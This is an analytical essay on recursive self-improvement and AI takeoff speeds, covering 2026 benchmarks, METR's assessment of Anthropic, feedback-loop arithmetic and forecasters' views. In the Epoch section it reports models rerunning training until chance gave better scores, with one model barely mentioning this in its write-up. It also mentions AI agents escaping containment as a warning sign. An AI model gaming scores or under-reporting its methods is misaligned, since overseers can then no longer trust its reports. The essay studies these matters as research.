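In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with skeptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than humans at almost everything, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. He calls even GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. However, he thinks computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics, so models could become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at most other work. He expects such models to make as much progress in one year as AI made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, producing systems that are general in the way people are.

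One listener, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of making AGI is deciding what to measure, because a model will exploit any flaw in the measure. Patel answered that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never read, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second measure would suit any kind of AI, including Byrnes's, and it tests the efficient learning that current models lack. But it only helps researchers recognise a better algorithm once someone has thought of it.

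Patel's view makes it harder to separate the two camps. Suppose that in 2028 a company's language models discover a brain-like learning algorithm, and an AI that uses it becomes superintelligent two months later. Byrnes would have been right that language models would not themselves become superintelligent, and that the new kind of AI would be weak only briefly. Christiano could reply that weaker AI systems had come first and had been doing valuable research, inside a company with huge data centres. People following the language models would have had some warning of the discovery, but they could not have told from the models' test scores what the new algorithm could do.

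Patel's scenario also doesn't require a small team in a basement to cause an abrupt takeoff. A company that can run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers is more likely to find the algorithm first, and even if a small team found it, the company could copy it and run it on far more chips. Someone could therefore consider the basement scenario very unlikely, as Greenblatt does, without concluding that takeoff will be smooth.

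The size of the break would depend on how much better than a language model an AI could be on the same hardware. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, the third researcher in the September discussion, said his question was how far the current recipe of Transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Automated researchers will find only modest improvements if that gap is small, but could find enormous ones if it is large, as Byrnes believes.

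### The proofs of 2026

The most dramatic evidence of what language models can discover comes from mathematics. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model drew on a distant branch of mathematics, and within weeks human mathematicians had substantially improved on its answer.

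On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results together, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and she called the code "alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors, and researchers in the area had previously relied on a few familiar ones.

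This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only rearrange what people have written. Moshkovitz was judging the central construction in her own specialty, so her surprise is worth taking seriously. She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. A strange construction can be original even if another would teach mathematicians more, but an AI looking for a better learning algorithm would only need to find one that works.

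Byrnes claims that the brain's algorithm is more powerful, which could be true even if language models can have new ideas, so this is weaker evidence against his claim than against the cruder one. Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, because the program Lean can check every step of a formal proof. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised version of that hypothesis, and the formal proof is 17.4 million lines long. An AI that can write and check work on that scale may succeed even if it learns much less efficiently than a person. Still, anyone who agrees with Byrnes now has to explain why a weaker algorithm solved problems that people, with the stronger one, had failed to solve for over a century.

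AI's progress in proving theorems was steep, but it had precursors. Less than five months after a result that people could quickly improve, there were hundreds that almost nobody had yet understood. Human researchers had been approaching some of the same goals. *The Mathocalypse* says that many of its author's colleagues were closing in on one of the quantum computing results, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumors of the AI proof. Other results broke barriers that had stood since the 1960s, including one on how fast very large numbers can be multiplied.

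No company pulled far ahead of its rivals in this period, at least in what it published. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Mathematicians had treated this question since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. OpenAI may have had its proof for some time and published in response, so the dates don't show exactly how close the two companies were. But releases on the same day are easier to explain if several developers are improving similar systems than if one of them has made a secret leap.

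Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues said a superintelligence would not emerge from a basement without warning. They said people would first see AI agents escaping containment and solving major mathematical problems. Aaronson thinks those warnings have now come. That fits the continuity camp's picture of the years before superintelligence, though Byrnes could say that the warnings concern language models and that there have been none yet for the new kind of AI he describes.

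### TasteVal

Proving a stated conjecture is only part of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept them secret so that models could not have seen the answers. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a coding agent, the same one in every run, carried it out. Each run could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

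The main measure was how much computing time a model needed to reach a given score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

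The final scores showed no such acceleration. Relative to the experts, they doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The difference may be partly because scores flatten out as a run goes on. Suppose the score rises as the fifth root of the hours spent. A model whose score is 15 percent higher at every point then reaches any given score in about half the time its rival needs, because 1.15⁵ is about 2. So whether research ability accelerated in December 2025 depends on the measure.

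Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted. Some tuned a known recipe, others combined known parts, and a few changed the structure of a part. None contained an entirely new part, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, including ones that failed. This is only weak evidence against Patel, whose argument requires language models to invent things, because the human experts did not invent anything by this standard either. Twenty percent of their solutions tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified one. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for a person to come up with the next Transformer, so the test can't show much about whether a model could.

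The results count against the view that language models lack any research judgment. Models now design experiments better than experienced people on problems with a quick and reliable score, but they do worse without one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Models were also worse than people at telling a real improvement from luck. The people with the strongest runs began by measuring how much results varied between identical attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

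### Inventing a training method

A test from Epoch AI came closer to what Patel's scenario requires. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each given 3,000 hours of chip time and told to invent a way of training language models after their initial training. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

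Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. A more generous assessment would give Sol 35 percent, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from older work that Sol had already learned about. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

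Newer models had probably read the human paper during training, but they still failed to match its results. Fable 5 also failed when the researchers gave it the text. This counts against the view that language models lack only ideas, because the models also struggled to carry out a known idea. The failures also weaken the claim that current models are already strong enough to find their own successors, since models that can't reproduce a moderate advance with the paper in front of them are unlikely to invent an equivalent of the cortex soon.

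However, the test covers only one invention and compares the models with a project that succeeded. Most human research ideas fail, and the test did not include a group of ordinary researchers working with the same budget. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have, and stronger ones have come out since.

Some evidence suggests that models are gradually becoming more inventive. In TasteVal, no model before GPT-5.6 Sol made structural changes to a known method in more than one in 30 solutions. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't add anything new to the best existing program, so they started from an older one and gained mostly by shortening the training. Fable added new ideas to the best program. If this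 continues, the first AI able to discover a new kind of learning algorithm will come after others that made lesser discoveries, as Christiano would predict, even if the algorithm itself then causes a jump.

### Choosing what to work on

Patel's scenario requires models that can pick promising research directions as well as pursue them, and models are still worse than people at picking them. METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 matched the labels from experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 77 percent for the researchers themselves. The labels record opinions rather than how the projects turned out, so a model with unusual but correct judgment would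 score badly.

The pattern is similar outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This suggests that choosing questions is harder for current models in general, not just in safety research or in the judgment of a few researchers.

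A company might partly make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas. Finding no inventions in 1,600 experiments is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 530, if the experiments were independent. At that rate, a million experiments would yield nearly 1,900 inventions. Most would probably be useless, so the company would need a way to recognise the one that mattered. If it could score them quickly and reliably, it could test them all, as mathematicians do with Lean. But if an algorithm's advantage appeared only in very large training runs, testing a thousand candidates at that scale would be far too expensive, and someone would have to judge in advance that this one was worth trying.

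## Whether automated AI research would accelerate itself

If AI learns to do every part of AI research well, including choosing which ideas deserve an expensive test, a company could run as many artificial researchers as its chips allow. Every better method they found would let the same chips run more of them. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, says this prospect is his main disagreement with both Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

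In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes a loop in which chips and data stay fixed, apart from the data AI generates itself. Better AIs use both more efficiently to make progress in AI research, which produces still better AIs. In a software-only intelligence explosion, this loop would continue through many factors of ten before fizzling out, and might deliver ten years of progress in six months. All three men expect AI to speed up research, but they disagree about whether each gain would be large enough to bring the next one sooner.

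### The simplest model

Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the total research effort so far. Let *r* be the number of times *S* doubles when *E* doubles once. If the software itself supplies all the effort, then

*S* ∝ *E*^*r* and d*E*/d*t* ∝ *S*

At *r* = 2, total effort must grow 1.41-fold for each doubling of efficiency. The next doubling takes 1.41 times as much new effort as the last, but the software now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 71 percent as long (1.41/2). At *r* = 0.5, total effort must quadruple for each doubling of efficiency. The next doubling then takes four times as much new effort at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before.

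| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 500 years |
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 3 years |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 20 months |

Yudkowsky's old claim was that self-improvement either fizzles or runs away, with very little room in between. In this model, that is correct if the loop continues forever, because only *r* = 1 gives steady exponential growth. But over a thousandfold gain, values of *r* fairly close to 1 produce a range of outcomes, and a person living through the first few years might have trouble telling *r* = 0.8 from *r* = 1.2.

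The model also shows that full automation isn't enough for an explosion. At *r* = 0.5, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Parker Whitfill, Tom Cunningham and seven other economists, says people often confuse full automation with an explosion. It defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. Whether that happens depends on how strongly AI capability raises research output, and how strongly research output raises AI capability.

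This simple arithmetic assumes that AI does all the research and that software twice as efficient supplies exactly twice as much useful effort. It also assumes that researchers never have to wait for chips to test their ideas, that *r* stays the same however many ideas they have used up, and that there is no delay between finding a method and benefiting from it. If each doubling requires a new three-month training run, then with *r* = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the fourth doubling will already take longer than the model predicts.

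### Chips for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time finding out which ideas work, and this takes chips as well as thought. Suppose thinking and programming take half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent as long, and even if AI makes that half instantaneous, the pace only doubles.

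That example assumes that thought can't replace experiments at all. A researcher with ten times as long to think might design better experiments, cancel hopeless ones early, or get more out of old results. Economists often represent this partial replacement with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is proportional to the product of labour and computing power, each raised to an exponent. If both matter equally, ten times the labour multiplies research output by the square root of ten, or about 3.2, and there is no ceiling. But the loop is harder to sustain, because doubling the software's efficiency speeds up research only 1.41-fold. Each doubling comes sooner than the last only if *r* exceeds 2.

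Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic version the two were substitutes, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely. In a second version, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they were complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. The result depends too much on the version chosen to settle the question, and nobody had data from a period in which AI did most of the research.

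Someone who expects an explosion can reply that better methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many tests at that level. This works well for ideas that show their value in small models, but badly for scale-dependent improvements, which researchers may have to test at close to the size of the largest models. Scale-dependent improvements made up most of the measured progress of the last decade.

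### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about exponential trends, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also thinks that AI's impressive results on capability measurements lead to much smaller gains in real research.

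If Naam's measure of strength corresponded directly to *r*, his estimate would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, and each doubling would take at least 16 times as long as the last. The correspondence is only rough, because a more detailed model divides the loop into several steps. But his estimate is so far below what an explosion would require that a small error in one of his numbers would not reverse his conclusion.

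His estimate could still be too low if a better AI is a better researcher as well as a cheaper one. Suppose each doubling of efficiency tripled the amount of useful research effort, because the AI also made wiser choices. The loop would then run away at any *r* above about 0.63. If *r* were as low as 0.2, though, each doubling would have to multiply useful effort by more than 32. People who expect an explosion therefore can't rely only on the general claim that AIs will be cleverer researchers. They need to show that *r* is much higher than past progress suggests, which might be true if larger computers have opened up many ideas that nobody has had time to try.

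Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data. He also expects progress to be incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. He and Kokotajlo disagree about whether that progress would accelerate itself enough to leave the rest of the economy behind.

### The work that AI can't yet do

A few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back the whole research process. If AI does 90 percent of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old pace, research speeds up about ninefold overall, and further improvement in the automated part adds very little. If AI then learns to do 99 percent of the work, the speed-up rises to about fiftyfold. Partial automation can therefore bring modest gains for a long time, then a much larger one rather suddenly as the last tasks are automated. Skeptics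 can use this argument to explain why there has been no dramatic acceleration so far, but it doesn't rule one out later.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The robot speeds up the harvest until the low apples are gone. People then have to pick the high ones about as slowly as before, until somebody builds a taller robot. So a burst of discoveries after each new model would not necessarily mean that the models were accelerating research in any lasting way. If each model could help build a better one, the bursts might run together. Lasting acceleration would then depend on whether the models improved faster than the remaining discoveries became harder to make.

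### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently people argued about this with almost no information from inside the companies. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over eleven weeks its staff had interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR didn't try out Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

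Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

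| Analysis of the index | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for it | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions, such as how difficult the tasks are, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark evidence alone is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. METR's confidence in a doubling also rests on evidence it could not publish.

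Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are close to what an outsider would need to estimate *r*. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep other developers from accelerating. This is believable, because knowing which methods work would help a rival, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR on the central finding.

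METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life".

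Research speeds up at any value of *r* when AI takes over work that people used to do, so a doubled pace doesn't show whether *r* is above 1. The gain fades as the easier ideas run out if *r* is low, and keeps growing if *r* is high. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts somewhat against Naam, who had written six weeks earlier that runaway acceleration was not visible. But his main claim was that the loop could not sustain itself, and a year of faster progress would be too little to refute that.

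Some people have suggested that the graph reflects one good model, not a change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that this was a fair reading when applied to the public models, because they showed a single step up at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models continue the steeper line.

A more serious objection is that the line did get steeper but may have done so for a different reason. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, responded to METR by comparing companies. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, the pace should now stay about the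 same.

The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits that explanation well. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR had also seen internal evidence on what caused the speed-up, and nostalgebraist had not. Even so, the objection is a reason for outsiders to give the graph less weight.

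### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there but took no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that people were underrating it. Cotra notes that progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If methods normally supply half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If they normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

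Human labour is only one of the inputs that produce better methods. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas assumption that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so a threefold gain in methods takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she gets a range of about four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so by October the required multiple might have reached about ten, equivalent to every Anthropic researcher doing ten days' work each day.

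Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual researcher could do. His evidence was that contributors at Anthropic were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. This is compatible with a tenfold increase, but it's a much weaker claim.

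If a better model speeds researchers up further, they will produce the next model sooner, and so on. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this loop would lead to superintelligence within a year. That is a fair warning about what might happen, but her own arithmetic shows how much labour the loop would require. To reach four times the old pace on the same assumptions, methods would have to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the old amount of labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Models only somewhat better than today's would have to supply the increase from 10 to about 50 times the old labour.

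Naam and Cotra both think that research gets harder as it proceeds and that companies need ever more labour just to keep the pace. Cotra thinks the supply of artificial labour may now be growing fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty, while Naam thinks it falls far short. Her figures count against the half-and-half example above, in which faster thinking could at most double the pace of research. Methods that improve 2.5 times as fast would already exceed that limit, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments or the estimate is too high.

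### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence, the *log-perplexity* (loss in predicting text) of the company's models before post-training. Pachocki's stated reason was that companies could use such a number to compare their models and set shared safety standards, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The test text was OpenAI's own code, which had been held out of training.

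Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress in about seven months as it used to make in four years.

The date of this break, which looks like the start of an explosion, may have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the break. A model code-named Spud appeared around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used its accumulated chips for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw calls this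 the hypothesis that others have to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

If gw is right, the fall in loss was a jump on this measure, caused by ordinary human work that arrived late. In that case, the steep line would flatten once OpenAI had used up its backlog. Automated research could also have contributed. Thirteen models from one company, with only a few after the break, can't show how much each cause mattered.

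Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that using it to limit AI development has drawbacks.

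The break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in its results on general capability indices. METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next piece of text without improving as much on tasks where it reasons at length. So the two best sets of company data both show acceleration, but in different companies, on different measures and perhaps for different reasons.

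### Where people stood in late 2026

The METR assessment led some forecasters to change their views substantially. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project converted it into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, since 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is about 1.74-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. They concluded that events were five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

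They now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simpler methods give dates from the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2028. One of these assumes the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and still reaches a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November, the median moved to February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2-fold for May made the median later again.

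The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was their biggest reason for changing their minds, and several of the other inputs are also Anthropic's reports about itself. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, many of the new forecasts are wrong for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say the modelling may contain some errors.

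Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. His main short-term worry is that automated AI research will rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into the next system.

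| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | A software-only explosion within about three years | 10 to 20 percent |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50 percent |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within one year, if nobody slows down | About one in three |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028, with no deliberate slowdown | 35 to 65 percent |

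These forecasts cover slightly different events, since superintelligence might arrive partly through new chips, and a software explosion might stop short of superintelligence. But Christiano's probability for three years must be at least as high as his probability for one, so his view on this subject is much closer to Kokotajlo's than to Erdil's.

Kokotajlo thinks that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot afterwards. He expects present weaknesses, such as the enormous amount of data that models need, to disappear fairly quickly during that acceleration. Erdil thinks the evidence is not strong enough for high confidence that AI research would keep accelerating itself through so many factors of ten. His median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to beat any video game on the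 Steam store and to fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027. They agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either was high enough to justify a serious plan.

### Fast takeoff without a break

Even at *r* = 2, efficiency rises continuously, so each system follows one that is only slightly worse, as Christiano argued in 2018. But the doublings come faster and faster. If the first takes six months, efficiency grows 32-fold in the first 17 months and another 32-fold in the next three. By the end of the tenth doubling, the system with half the efficiency is only eight days old.

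In eight days, a laboratory could start using the weaker system in its own research, but hospitals would not have time to adopt it, governments would not have time to pass a law about it, and perhaps no one outside the company would even learn that it exists. Christiano argues that powerful AI will arrive in a world already transformed by slightly weaker AI, but this depends on the weaker AI having time to spread. A fast enough feedback loop would remove that time, even with no break in the capability curve. In the mathematical model, the curve even reaches infinity on a definite date, though in practice it would flatten at some physical limit.

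Christiano's forecasts seem to have changed in light of this possibility. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. According to a second-hand report from mid-2026, he now gives only a 40 percent chance that takeoff will be slow by his own test, which is based on doublings of world output. If the report is accurate, the best-known defender of slow takeoff now thinks a fast one is more likely. He could still believe that each system will have a slightly weaker predecessor.

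Paul Christiano doesn't expect an orderly transition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing very little chance of making it "in a way that looks smooth". Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes a world remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

Whether someone expects continuous or abrupt progress therefore no longer indicates how much warning they expect. Kokotajlo and Christiano both describe a continuous process in which improving language models do more and more of their developers' research, and both think it could end in superintelligence very soon. Erdil accepts the same process but expects full automation to take many years longer. Byrnes expects an abrupt jump to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built, so a low estimate of *r* for language models would not reassure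 him.

Noah Smith, the economist and blogger who published Naam's essay, has grown skeptical that an intelligence explosion is the right subject for people who care about AI safety (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). He had written in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not it explodes in 2027. Thirteen years of very fast progress, however, would give governments and researchers time to study a series of dangerous systems and respond to them, while a loop with eight-day doublings would not.

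## Why the same evidence has not settled the matter

METR's assessment of Anthropic led some forecasters to change their predicted dates within weeks, but the argument about whether progress will be abrupt has lasted eighteen years, through AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AI's proofs of famous conjectures. Stubbornness may explain some of this, but two people can also reason well from the same evidence and still disagree for a very long time.

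### Starting far apart

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a person should revise a probability. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 80 percent is 4 to 1 and 20 percent is 1 to 4. The person multiplies their current odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose Ann puts the chance of a continuous takeoff at 80 percent and Ben puts it at 20 percent. They both learn something that is 1.5 times as likely if takeoff will be continuous as if it will be abrupt. Ann's odds rise from 4 to 6, or about 86 percent, and Ben's rise from 0.25 to 0.375, or about 27 percent. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 60 percentage points to 58. If they had started at 50 and 5 percent, the same evidence would have taken them to 60 and 7 percent, so the gap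 would have grown even though both moved towards continuity.

Seven independent pieces of evidence of this strength would bring Ben to 81 percent, about where Ann began. But evidence about takeoff is rarely independent. Companies keep releasing slightly better language models, and once Ann and Ben both expect this to continue, the next release hardly surprises either of them. Greenblatt summed up years of events in one modest update, estimating that early investment in AI favoured continuity by two to one.

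Under some conditions, shared evidence must end a disagreement. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of online argument, describes two well-known theorems. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who follow Bayes' rule will come to agree about future events if they observe the same infinite sequence of evidence and neither is dogmatic at the start. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't disagree if they started with the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Neither theorem helps much with takeoff, because the evidence is short and incomplete and the two camps never started from the same probabilities. Yudkowsky and Christiano knew each other's opinions very well by the end of 2021, but they lacked the common starting point that Aumann's theorem also requires.

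### Opposite readings of one result

Ann and Ben at least agreed about which way the evidence pointed. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people who agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis must shift their beliefs in the same direction. People with different background assumptions can shift in opposite directions without either making a mistake. In one example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

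Commenters in a 2025 online discussion similarly disagreed about whether takeoff had begun. One pointed out that Christiano had defined slow takeoff by doublings of world output. Since no such doubling had happened, the commenter argued, takeoff had not started and nobody had yet had much chance to see whether it would be slow. Another replied that takeoff had begun because AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics, though the systems were far more uneven than people used to imagine. The first commenter answered that if takeoff had begun, it looked fast by Christiano's standard, because weaker AI had clearly not transformed the world yet.

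Both commenters were looking at capable AI in a fairly ordinary economy. Suppose Ann assumes that businesses take years to adopt anything new. She therefore pays more attention to the long series of improving models, and finds the situation 1.5 times as likely under continuity as under discontinuity. Ben assumes that a gradual takeoff would have shown up in the economy by now, so he finds it 1.5 times as likely under discontinuity. Ann's confidence in continuity rises to 86 percent and Ben's falls to 14, which leaves them 71 points apart.

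In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in this way about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of practice. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that the result, if true, refuted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. By one estimate, the best comparable program from DeepMind would have needed four times as much practice. Christiano replied that few people had been working on this problem. He guessed that the two previous years had brought a fourfold and then a twofold improvement, so another fourfold improvement did not much surprise him. A large jump in a crowded field with a lot of money at stake would have surprised him much more.

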